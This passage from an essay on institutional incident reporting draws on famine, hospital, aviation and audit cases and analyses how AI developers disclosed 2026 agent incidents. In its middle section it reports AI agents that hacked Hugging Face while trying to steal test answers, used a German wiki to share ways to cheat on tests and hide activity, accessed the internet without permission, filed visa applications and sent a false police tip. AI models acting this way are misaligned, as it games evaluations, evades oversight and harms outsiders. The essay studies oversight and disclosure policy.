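This is good evidence that provincial officials knew. It is weaker evidence that Beijing did not, because that inference assumes the central government would have been able and willing to help if it had known. It was able to help, since it held 16.5 million tons of grain in 1960 and had sent relief after the floods of 1954 and 1956. Its willingness is disputed. Fan and colleagues argue that Mao would not have let millions of peasants die, because he needed their support. Zhou (2016), in *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence*, concludes from Chinese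 archives that the failure of the Great Leap was soon evident and that officials purposely ignored it. Some reports of shortages also reached the central government in 1959. It told local officials to find their own solutions, and some months later they replied that everything was under control.

A third explanation is that planning was too rigid. In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61*, Meng, Qian and Yared show that the regions that produced the most food per person in 1959 had the highest death rates, as one would expect if the state took grain according to old expectations and could not easily collect or use new information. Fan and colleagues reply, in a preliminary draft, that the state had adjusted its demands to bad harvests in other years and failed to do so only in 1959 and 1960. The two accounts overlap, since a planner who receives false figures will look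 rigid.

When Mao did want to know about conditions in the countryside, late in 1960, he asked his bodyguards, whose careers did not depend on the harvest, to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw.

### Hospitals that miss harm to patients

Bad news also goes unreported where nobody fears a purge. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) identified cases in which hospitals harmed patients and checked whether the hospitals' own systems had recorded them. In its first study, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, published in January 2012, hospitals had missed 86% of the events. In a follow-up published in July 2025, they had missed 49%, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*.

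Some of that improvement may come from a broader count. The 2012 title refers to incident reporting systems, whereas the follow-up, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, also counted events that hospitals caught through other kinds of surveillance. Medical record reviews and real-time patient monitoring, which don't require anyone to come forward, seem to have caught most of the events. Of 94 captured events, hospitals found 54% through record reviews and 40% through real-time monitoring, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

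Fear does not appear to be the main reason for the gaps. Open Minds reported in *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half Of Patient Harm Events Among Medicare Beneficiaries* that staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm, and in other cases said that recording such events was not standard practice. HHS OIG blamed narrow definitions of harm. A nurse who applies a narrow definition is not withholding information, because she sees nothing to report. The managers who chose the definition may have wanted the hospital to look safer by counting less harm. Hospitals were no better at capturing severe events than temporary ones.

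Staff who did report might reasonably have doubted that it was worthwhile. Hospitals had investigated 17 of the 48 captured events that HHS OIG had enough information to follow up, and even fewer investigations led to any improvement. Staff have little reason to spend twenty minutes on a report that changes nothing, even when they can't be punished for it.

Hospitals report even less to outside authorities. HHS OIG's companion memorandum, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, covers reports to state governments and to the federal agency that runs Medicare. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* page also lists a finding that nursing homes failed to report 43% of the falls that caused residents major injury and put them in hospital.

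### Reporting to someone who cannot punish

American aviation separates the people who receive safety reports from the people who can punish those who file them. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration began to offer some protection to pilots and others who reported safety problems. But it was asking them to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 it gave NASA, which has no power over pilots, the job of receiving and analysing the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System removes identifying details before it adds a report to its database.

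The FAA may still learn of a violation in some other way and record it against the pilot. It will waive the fine or suspension, however, if:

- the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it;
- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

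FAA rules also bar the agency from using the reports themselves as evidence against the people who sent them, unless the reports concern crimes or accidents. NASA passes those reports on to the authorities.

NASA warns that the number of reports in its aviation safety database doesn't show how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary. Suppose that in a year pilots stray from their assigned altitude 1,000 times and report 30% of those errors, and enter a runway without permission 400 times and report 90%. The database will hold 300 reports of the more common error and 360 of the rarer one. Trends can also mislead. If failures fall from 100 to 60 while the share reported rises from 20% to 50%, the number of reports rises from 20 to 30. A principal who thinks this means things are getting worse and punishes someone will soon get fewer reports. The database is useful for learning what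 kinds of things go wrong and how.

### Do safe harbours excuse negligence?

People object that protecting those who report their own failures also protects them from the consequences of carelessness. Whether it does depends on how much protection they get.

Suppose a failure has a 10% chance of being discovered and carries a penalty of 100, so the expected penalty for staying silent is 10. If the penalty is also 100 for people who report their own failures, nobody will report. If it is 9 instead, everyone does better by reporting, and the expected penalty for a failure falls only from 10 to 9. Someone who could prevent the failure by spending 8 on precautions still has a reason to do so. Kaplow and Shavell showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) that an enforcer can get confessions this way without giving up deterrence. With complete immunity, the expected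 penalty falls to zero and the precaution is no longer worth taking. The objection that leniency encourages negligence is therefore strong against blanket immunity but weak against a discount.

The calculation assumes that the penalty can be set precisely and that everyone knows the odds of discovery. These conditions rarely hold for hospitals, airlines or AI developers. The aviation rules are cruder and waive the whole penalty, except for deliberate violations or incompetence. A pilot with a recent violation cannot rely on them, so a careless pilot may escape a penalty once but not every year.

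It is harder to tell whether such promises produce candour. Pilots send NASA a great many reports, but nobody knows how many errors they leave out. The promise is most valuable to a pilot who suspects that a controller noticed the mistake, because the FAA can penalize only errors it learns about from another source. It offers much less to a pilot whose error nobody else saw, yet the principal has no other way of finding those errors. For these, NASA's anonymity and the pilot's own wish to warn others probably matter more than the waiver. A proper test would compare the reports with an independent record, such as flight data, as HHS OIG compared hospitals' systems with the harm it had identified itself.

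American health care has a weaker form of protection. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 made information that hospitals share with specialist patient safety organizations confidential and largely kept it out of court. HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) concluded that the programme had "fallen short" in promoting national learning and improvement. That conclusion concerns what came of the information rather than how honest the hospitals were, but it does show that legal protection is not enough. Legal protection also can't help with the 46% of missed events that staff did not recognize as harm. The case for safe harbours is strongest where people know they have made a mistake and fear the penalty for admitting it, and where the principal will act on what they say.

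### Leaders who do not look

All of these remedies depend on the principal wanting to know. In *Administrative Feedback* (1973), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman studied nine US federal bureaus and found that reports, inspections and outside complaints gave their leaders ample means of learning whether subordinates were carrying out policy. Leaders who remained ignorant often could have found out but did not look.

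Harrison records that the Soviet party's control commission, one of several bodies that were supposed to watch officials, apologized in 1961 for failing to put together the warnings it had received about false farm accounts. China's leaders heard of food shortages in 1959 and accepted the assurance that the shortages were over.

A leader can benefit from not knowing about a failure. Once he learns of it, he must either spend money and make enemies fixing it or answer for leaving it alone. If he never asks, he can later say that nobody told him, or that he had good reason to believe what he heard. When Aristov had to explain why Moscow had dismissed a convincing warning from one of Riazan's districts, he pointed to a denial signed by some 60 local people and asked how the leadership could have disbelieved so many comrades.

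## What AI developers and operators disclose

AI developers are in the middle of the reporting chain, between the AI agents they run and the government and public above them. Several incidents in 2026 are documented with enough dates to show how information about problems moves up this chain. The important dates are when the incident happened, when the developer found out, and when it first told anyone outside. A long gap between the first two dates suggests poor monitoring, while a long gap between the last two suggests withholding.

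### The breach at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure earlier that week. Hugging Face did not know whose agent system it was and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

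On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had carried out the attack while it was testing their hacking ability. The models were trying to get the solutions to the test. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* dates the attack to 11 July.

OpenAI seems not to have known for nine of those ten days. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) pieced together the sequence from a talk OpenAI gave in August. OpenAI began investigating a break-in to its own systems on 19 July. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials it had found during the investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them. OpenAI realized only then that it was looking at the same incident.

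Some people at OpenAI knew that its agents were misbehaving weeks before the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and other agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert from a monitoring tool led to the same message board, and the on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led it to act earlier.

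One team at a company can therefore know something that the executives who decide what to publish do not, much as Wells Fargo's human resources department held data that nobody had added up. When OpenAI "knew" depends on which of its employees one counts.

OpenAI also commissioned two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, but asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Both warnings fell outside that window, but OpenAI included them in its own report.

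The attack became public quickly because the victim was a technology company with people watching its systems. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* notes that some other organizations that OpenAI and Anthropic models targeted that summer never noticed. They depended on the developer to find the intrusion and tell them. OpenAI wrote on 28 July that its models had also got into four accounts on four other services, and that it was notifying those services' owners directly.

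In the weeks after the breach, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models, too, had hacked real systems during tests. This may be the pattern Kwon described, in which bad news from elsewhere makes silence look worse and managers release reports they had been holding back. Or the two companies may have reviewed their records after July and found incidents they had missed. Either explanation would account for the burst of announcements, and only the date on which each company first knew of its incidents would show which is right.

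### The wiki that OpenAI did not mention

In May 2026 OpenAI's agents began using a dormant German wiki for programmers as a message board. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, and the agents added roughly 17,000 posts. They shared ways to cheat on tests and to hide what they were doing.

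A small group of outside researchers found the posts in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorized agent activity, and published their findings on 4 September. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had by then known for weeks. NDTV carried the Reuters story as *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*. OpenAI confirmed the incident the day after the researchers published.

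OpenAI knew about the German activity but withheld it. Before publication, a spokesperson said that the company could not respond to a report it had not seen, and that the activity did not belong in the report on the Hugging Face breach because the two were unrelated. In a statement on 5 September, quoted in The Business Times' *OpenAI acknowledges agents' misuse of German wiki* (2026), OpenAI said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. It later added that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

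Reuters' sources said that executives were dealing with the fallout from July, and that some people inside OpenAI, including legal advisers, resisted attempts to widen the investigation. The company said that claims about its lawyers discouraging investigation were false.

The claim that this was not a security incident is defensible, because anyone may edit the wiki. The claim about resemblance is weaker, because if agents repeat on a public website what they have already done inside the company, outsiders learn that the first case was not a one-off. OpenAI was able to stay silent because there is no reporting standard, but that does not explain why it chose to.

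The evidence survived because OpenAI did not control it. The researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and observed repeated visits to the site by OpenAI employees. Like the email receipts in the branch example, those visits make it hard for OpenAI to claim it did not know.

On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing misalignment, the industry's word for AI behaviour that developers did not intend. According to a Reuters story in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, employees can flag a case, and the company's safety and alignment teams investigate it and decide whether to tell the public. They may publish before they can fully explain the behaviour. OpenAI released six reports with the framework, covering cases dating back to October 2025. It warned that the reports do not include every known case, show how often such behaviour occurs or reflect its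 full range of severity.

OpenAI still decides what to publish, so outsiders cannot check what it leaves out. The framework could, however, help them challenge omissions. Once a company has published its criteria, its silence implies that nothing meeting them has happened, and an outsider who then finds a case like the wiki can show that this is false. Without criteria, OpenAI could always answer that it had broken no promise. According to The Standard, OpenAI had acknowledged some other incidents, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, only after third parties reported them.

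### Anthropic's visa applications and police tip

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, did not tell the US State Department until 8 October that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form, one in May and 19 in August. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, reports that the department had processed none of them. The next day, Anthropic published a report that confirmed several incidents without naming the systems involved.

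Another incident was a false report of a killing, which the model sent to the police in Philadelphia. *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, from the Polish news site RMF24, says that Anthropic detected these incidents in late September. *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*, from the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, says that the company concealed the tip for more than two months before telling the police. These accounts cannot both be right. If Anthropic found the tip in late September, it withheld the news for two or three weeks at most. The two months would then have to be counted from when the model sent the tip, and Anthropic could not have been concealing it for most of that time because it had not yet noticed it.

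| Incident | Happened | Developer knew | Public heard | First to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | From 11 July | 20 July, with warning signs from late May | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI | Hugging Face |
| German wiki | From May | Some weeks before 4 September | 4 September from researchers; 5 September from OpenAI | Probably OpenAI |
| Visa applications | May and August | Late September | 9 October from Anthropic | Anthropic |
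| Philadelphia police tip | Probably by early August | Late September | By 10 October from Anthropic | Anthropic |

OpenAI itself disclosed the Hugging Face case ten days after the first event and the wiki case more than three months after. Anthropic was the slowest, disclosing the visa applications case more than four months after the first event. The wiki is the only one of these cases in which a company seems to have decided to say nothing at all once it knew.

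### What the counts measure

Manifold Security, an AI security company, keeps a ledger of publicly reported incidents in which AI agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. On 30 October it listed 59, dating from July 2025 to September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version.

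The 70-day figure probably understates the typical delay, even though a company that sells protection against rogue agents gains if people worry about them. An incident that began after 21 August could be in the ledger on 30 October only if it was disclosed in less than 70 days, so slower disclosures from that period are missing. The figure also counts from the first action, so it combines the time a company took to notice the incident with the time it then took to disclose it. Under this measure, the wiki and the visa applications would look similar.

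The ledger cannot show how often companies withhold. The number of incidents that developers disclose is

disclosed = incidents that happen × share that developers notice × share of those that they disclose.

Only the left-hand side is public. Suppose, for simplicity, that all 59 disclosures came from the developers themselves. Very different rates of withholding would produce the same number:

| Incidents that happened | Share noticed | Incidents known to developers | Share of known incidents withheld |
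|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 90 | 34% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 88% |
| 1,000 | 7% | 70 | 16% |

The developers in the third row are fairly honest but can detect very little. A rise in disclosures is as hard to interpret as a rise in reports to NASA.

Estimating the rate requires a second source of incidents that does not depend on the developer. American aviation has one for collisions with wildlife. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a study which estimated that 91% of these collisions involving commercial aircraft reached the regulator's reporting systems, and at least ten other systems added reports to the central one. For AI agents, one could collect incidents that outsiders discovered and check how many the developer already knew about. This would require access to the developer's records. The sample would also lean towards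 incidents that leave public traces, such as edits to a wiki, and miss those that stay inside a customer's network.

The AI Agent Index, which researchers at Cambridge and other universities compile, counts missing safety information instead of incidents. It covers 30 prominent AI agents and what was public about them at the end of 2025. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* gives the main results:

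- Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents.
- They provided no data from third-party tests for 23.
- They had published known security incidents or concerns for five.
- They had published a system card, a formal safety and evaluation document, about the agent itself for four.

When a result is unpublished, the developer may be hiding it, or nobody may have run the test. The Index cannot distinguish the two. Because nearly all developers are silent, a customer also can't treat silence as a bad sign about any particular agent. But the Index also found that developers disclose much more about what their agents can do than about how safe they are. Milgrom's salesman would do the same, and this pattern weakens the excuse that publishing is too much trouble.

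Disclosure also has gaps when a company builds an agent on another developer's model. Outside China, almost all the agents in the Index run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Leon Staufer, who led the update, said that many developers address the safety of the underlying model but disclose little or nothing about the agent built on it. An agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions, so a business that buys one may get a careful report about the model and no safety information about the product. Among agents for business use, 63% of the safety-related fields in the Index were empty.

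### What the law makes them report

No general American law requires a developer to disclose dangerous AI behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm, according to a Reuters explainer of 16 September carried by CNA. Older laws cover some consequences of such behaviour. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days if they determine it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people whose personal data they have exposed, and health and finance have their own rules.

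These laws apply equally to operators and developers, and they leave the same kind of gap in what must be reported. If a company's AI agent deletes some of its customers' files, but no personal data is exposed and the loss is too small to matter to investors, the company may have no duty under these laws to tell any regulator.

Three state laws deal with AI developers directly: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All of them require developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident", and they define it identically. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, tested the definition on the Hugging Face breach. It has four categories. Three of them require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, and so do not apply. The fourth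 has several elements, and an incident must meet all of them:

| Element | Reasons to think the breach meets it | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model used deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | The models got past OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers | They may have used every available means without trying to hide it |
| It did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour | The test was meant to measure hacking in a closed environment and not to provoke an attack on a real company | It was still an evaluation of hacking |
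| The incident demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk | The models could attack real systems by themselves | Nobody was hurt, the financial damage was limited, and most improvements in AI raise the potential for harm |

Arnold and Llerena consider the last element the hardest to satisfy. OpenAI called the breach unprecedented and said it showed that the models' measured hacking abilities are real outside the laboratory, which slightly supports the case that this element is met. But showing that an ability exists is not quite the same as showing that risk has increased.

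Because an incident must meet every element of the definition, the duty to report is narrow even when each element is arguably met. If a company's lawyers put the chances at 70%, 80% and 30%, and treat them as independent, the chance that the company must report is about 17%. The definition is also somewhat circular, because only an investigation can establish whether a model deceived its developer, and the report is supposed to help outsiders decide whether to investigate. The visa applications look even harder to fit into the definition, as does the wiki, where the agents discussed hiding their behaviour but did no obvious damage.

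Where the laws do apply, they require little more than the date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena list what such a report would leave out, including how hard it was to escape the test environment, how long OpenAI took to detect the breach and whether it had seen similar behaviour before. OpenAI volunteered in August that it had seen such behaviour before.

The European Union's AI Act will require providers to report "serious incidents" to national regulators once that part applies, as Wei and Heim describe. The EU also has a code of practice for developers of general-purpose models, which OpenAI signed. The code sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the wiki incident doesn't fit cleanly into either category, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI had written its *Frontier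 Governance Framework* to meet the requirements of both California and the code, and the framework lists loss of control among the risks that the company assesses. A company can follow such a framework without telling anyone about an episode like the one on the wiki.

### The White House demands reports, then offers relief

On 9 October, the day Anthropic published its report, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies that they must disclose security incidents involving their models and repair the damage. President Trump had created the task force five days earlier. ("Super intelligence" is his administration's term for AI.) The Force called notification a national security obligation but named no penalty for failing to comply. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the demand a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

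It is doubtful whether companies are legally required to report. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force discussed no new laws or rules when it adopted its charter on 15 October. One of its vice chairs still had to build the system through which companies would report. On 17 October the Force's head, Jay Clayton, used the visa case to explain why it was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). The Force had described reporting as already mandatory a week earlier.

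The approach seems to have changed in November. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software company's website, the Force advised federal agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, initially for 12 months. Officials reportedly thought the existing standards for taking action discouraged companies from sharing information. The advice is weaker than a rule, and the details are uncertain because the item relies on an unnamed official.

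Waiving punishment can encourage candour, as in aviation, but it gives companies little reason to disclose if they expected no penalty. The Force had little to waive in November because it had not named any penalties in October.

Federal agencies also control only some of the consequences a developer fears. Alabama's attorney general had already sent OpenAI a subpoena over the Hugging Face breach, and other states' attorneys general had asked it to preserve documents. Advice to federal agencies does not bind state attorneys general, nor does it stop victims from suing or customers from leaving. A company weighing whether to report might therefore sensibly keep quiet despite the offer.

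### Should the duties be wider?

Arnold and Llerena argue that developers should have to report more, and sooner. A company's most capable models are often unreleased, and may run with fewer safeguards than its public ones, so an outsider who studies only released products will miss the most informative failures. Arnold and Llerena would base the duty to report on how much an event could change what the government or the public believes about the risks. Surprising behaviour, signs of advanced hacking ability and security failures would all qualify, even if no one had been hurt.

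A duty to disclose would also treat candid and secretive companies alike. Under a voluntary system, a company that publishes its failures gets questioned, while its quieter competitors look safer than they are. Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications within about three weeks of finding them. Clayton responded by demanding immediate and full transparency from Anthropic, according to RMF24. The demand was not unfair, since Anthropic's model had caused the trouble, but a competitor that had never searched its records would not have faced it.

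Hugging Face, the wiki's readers, the State Department and the Philadelphia police each held evidence of what an AI agent had done, so developers are not the only source of information about incidents. Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine industries and found that several collect reports from many groups. The aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different kinds of employee. A system that also took reports from operators and victims would depend less on any one company's candour.

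The most common objection to required reporting is the burden it creates, and this has some merit. Engineers should not have to fill in forms while they are trying to contain a breach, and a vague duty could produce more reports than a small agency can handle. The wiki alone could count as one incident or as thousands. Arnold and Llerena would let companies send a short notice at once and the full report later, and would allow periodic reports for less urgent events. Their proposal addresses timing better than volume, where Grossman's warning about broad duties still applies.

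The objection from secrecy is easier to answer, because a regulator can receive details that it does not publish. A report can reveal trade secrets, or a weakness that others could exploit before anyone repairs it, but those are reasons to control who reads the report. Secrecy can also go too far. Arnold and Llerena point out that some state laws restrict what the state may share, so a warning about a national security risk could sit unread in an agency with no power to act on it.

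A wider duty to report could also discourage companies from looking for incidents. Suppose searching old logs costs a developer 2 and has a 50% chance of finding an incident, and finding it early is worth 10. Without a duty to report, the expected gain from searching is 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3. If each report then does the developer 8 in harm through legal trouble and bad publicity, the expected gain becomes 0.5 × (10 − 8) − 2 = −1, and the developer stops searching. If the harm is only 4, the expected gain is 1 and the developer still searches. The risk therefore depends on how much reporting harms the developer, and it is smaller if outsiders are likely to find the incident anyway.

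Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely succeed at both teaching an industry about its failures and punishing those responsible, because the threat of fines deters voluntary reports. They suggest a separate system for each purpose. Arnold and Llerena would let companies pool and anonymize some reports, so that finding a problem hurts a company less. They would also set minimum standards for risk assessments, so that a company cannot avoid its duty by examining its models carelessly. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, wants the government to be able to check for itself. He says in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* that the government will not "sit around and wait" for companies to report that they have done their work.

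## Inspections, random audits and automatic records

A government that doesn't wait for developers' reports has to check for itself, and it can't check everything. A head office with 200 branches has the same problem. It can audit a few branches each year, wait for customers to complain, or install a system that records the work whatever the manager does. All three cost less than watching everyone, but each misses different failures.

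### How many cases to audit

Audits deter a subordinate when the penalty he can expect for hiding something is at least as large as what he gains by hiding it. Write *a* for the chance that the principal audits a case, *d* for the chance that an audit finds what the subordinate hid, *P* for the penalty and *G* for the gain. Hiding does not pay if

*a* × *d* × *P* ≥ *G*.

Suppose a branch manager gains 10 by leaving a loss out of a report, an audit finds such a loss 80% of the time, and the penalty is 100. Head office then has to audit 10 / (0.8 × 100) = 12.5% of branches, or 25 out of 200. If the employment contract caps the penalty at 20, it has to audit 62.5%, or 125 branches. Worse audits also push the number up:

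| Penalty | Audits needed if each finds 80% of hidden losses | Audits needed if each finds 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 50 | 25% | 50% |
| 20 | 62.5% | No rate is high enough |
| 10 | No rate is high enough | No rate is high enough |

Where no rate is high enough, a manager who expects an audit every year will still hide the loss. (An auditor whose fee comes from the branch may find so little that the whole table is irrelevant.)

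Raising the penalty to 1,000 would reduce the audits needed to 1.25% of branches, but few managers could pay that much, and those who could would have a strong reason to bribe the auditor. Auditors also make mistakes. If they wrongly accuse an honest manager in 30% of audits, honesty lowers the chance of a penalty in an audit only from 80% to 30%. With a penalty of 100, head office then has to audit 10 / (0.5 × 100) = 20% of branches instead of 12.5%.

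If the principal audits 12.5% of cases and audits detect 80% of the hidden losses in those cases, a hidden loss has a 10% chance of being discovered, the same as in the earlier safe-harbour example. Without audits, a reduced penalty for confessing would give agents no incentive to confess, because hidden losses would go undetected.

Head office should choose the branches by lot. If it visits each branch every eighth year, the average rate is still 12.5%, but a manager who had the auditors in last year knows that they won't be back for seven. (This matters less if auditors go through all the records since their last visit.)

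Random audits also help estimate how common a problem is. Suppose auditors who miss a fifth of hidden problems check 50 reports at random and find something hidden in five. The best guess is that 12.5% of all reports hide something, though with so few audits the true share could be anywhere from about 4% to 27%. Auditing only suspicious reports can't produce such an estimate, and neither can counting the incidents that companies choose to announce. Random audits are much worse at finding rare disasters. If one report in 100 hides something, 50 random audits have a 60% chance of missing every such report, even if the auditors never overlook anything in the reports they check.

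Effective audits tend to look like a waste of money. If an audit rate of 12.5% deters every manager from hiding losses, the auditors find nothing, and head office is tempted to cancel the audits. Suppose an audit costs 2 and has a 0.8 chance of finding a hidden loss, and finding one is worth 40 to head office. If head office audits only when it expects the benefit to exceed the cost, some managers can hide losses, up to the point where an audit just pays for itself. That happens when the share of managers who hide a loss, times 0.8 × 40, equals 2, so about 6% of them go on hiding losses. Head office can avoid this by publicly committing to an audit rate and keeping to it even in years when the auditors find nothing.

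### Which reports to check

A principal can also decide whether to inspect based on the content of a report. Robert Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied contracts in which one side sees the result of a venture and the other has to pay to verify it. In the best such contract, the principal accepts reports of high results without checking them and inspects reports of low results, which would let the subordinate hand over less.

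A landlord has a tenant whose harvest is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Only the tenant sees the harvest unless the landlord pays 5 to inspect it. They agree on a rent of 40, and if the tenant reports a harvest below 40, the landlord inspects and takes all of it. A tenant who harvests 70 owes 40 whether the report is 50, 70 or 90, so the tenant has no reason to lie among these and the landlord has no reason to check. Reporting 30 would bring an inspection and save the tenant nothing. The landlord inspects in 40% of years and collects 32 on average, or 30 after paying for inspections. The rent could not rise with the reported harvest without inspections, because every tenant would report the smallest harvest that nobody checks. Bank loans work in much the same way, with the bank examining a borrower's books only after a default.

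The principal must reverse the rule when a subordinate wants to look successful. The officials in Riazan gained from announcing that they had met the meat plan, so Moscow should have inspected the regions that reported success. If it had inspected only the regions that admitted falling short, it would have missed Riazan and taught the others not to admit shortfalls. A factory director who fears a higher target is more like Townsend's tenant, so the ministry should check his claims that he can't produce more. In each case, the principal should check the kind of report that a dishonest subordinate would most want to send.

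Townsend's basic rule assumes that the principal either always inspects a given report or never does, but he also showed that inspecting low reports at random can be cheaper. The audit condition explains why, since a heavy penalty for lying can deter a tenant even when an inspection is not certain.

### Patrols and complaints

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz (1984) distinguished two ways the US Congress oversees federal agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, looking for violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups the means to challenge an agency's decisions, and steps in when they complain. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that members of Congress sensibly preferred fire alarms, because other people bear much of the burden and the complaints point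 to violations that somebody cares about. They therefore rejected the view among scholars that the shortage of patrols showed Congress was neglecting oversight.

Patrols miss violations outside the sample and ones inspectors don't recognize. Complaints miss harm that victims never notice, harm spread so thinly that nobody bothers to object, and harm to people who are afraid to speak. Hugging Face reported its own breach, but the German wiki had hardly any users left to complain.

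*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) tested both methods in 608 Indonesian villages, each about to build a road with a government grant. A typical grant was about $8,800, more than a village's usual annual budget. In 283 villages, officials learned before construction began that government auditors would certainly examine the project. In the other villages, the chance of an audit stayed at about 4%.

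To measure theft, Olken needed figures that the officials did not control. Engineers dug ten holes in each finished road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken then compared the estimated cost with what the village said it had spent. Some material always blows away or sinks, so he also built four short test roads to measure how much is lost when nobody steals.

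About 27.7% of the money was missing in villages without the promised audit and 19.2% in those with it. Olken's estimates of the reduction ranged from 4.8 to 9.1 percentage points, depending on the method and on which parts of the project he counted, and he settled on about eight. The threat of an audit seems to have been enough to reduce the losses. The engineers took their measurements before the final round of audits, and villages that had not yet seen an auditor did about as well as those that had.

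Almost a fifth of the money still disappeared when an audit was certain. With *a* equal to 1, the condition depends only on detection and the penalty, and these were evidently too weak to deter many officials. Auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but they were mostly procedural. In 50% the daily ledger did not follow the rules, in 38% officials had not bought supplies by the proper procedure, and in 17% receipts were missing. Villages with better paperwork tended to have less money missing, but few, if any, of the findings would have supported a prosecution, and problems this common did little to distinguish theft from careless bookkeeping.

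The auditors read their findings aloud at a village meeting, so officials mainly risked embarrassment and perhaps losing the next election. Olken estimated that audits would cut the missing share to about 6% where the village head faced re-election within two years. Even with such weak penalties, an audit reduced theft by about $468 per village and cost about $335. He suspected that auditing a quarter or half of the villages might achieve most of this reduction for less money, but he tested only audit rates of 4% and 100%.

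Olken's test of complaints focused on the meetings where officials have to account for the money. Javanese villagers consider it rude to turn up without an invitation, and the village head normally decides who gets one. Olken's team sent 300 or 500 invitations before each meeting in about a third of the villages, and in another third it sent invitations with anonymous comment forms attached. Invitations alone raised attendance by about 15 people, or 40%. In the villages that received forms, people filled in about 140 for each meeting.

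The missing share fell by 1.5 to 3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no effect. Invitations reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 points but had no effect on missing materials, which make up more than two thirds of a road's cost. Villagers seemed, if anything, to know more about the missing materials, so the difference was probably one of motive. A worker who complains about unpaid wages may get his own money back, while one who complains about thin gravel takes a personal risk for a road that everyone shares.

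The comment forms reduced theft by 5 to 9 points when schools handed them out. When neighbourhood heads distributed them, theft did not fall, but the comments were more favourable. Olken attributes this to the heads giving the forms to people who already supported the project.

Complaints therefore work well for failures with an identifiable victim who could get something back. A customer whose files an AI agent has deleted will probably complain. If a developer skips some safety precautions and slightly raises the risk for everyone, nobody may have enough at stake to complain, so the government has to send inspectors.

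### Records that the subordinate does not write

Audits are expensive partly because the auditor has to reconstruct what happened. Comparing a self-report with an existing record costs less, and if the comparison is automatic, the principal can do it in every case.

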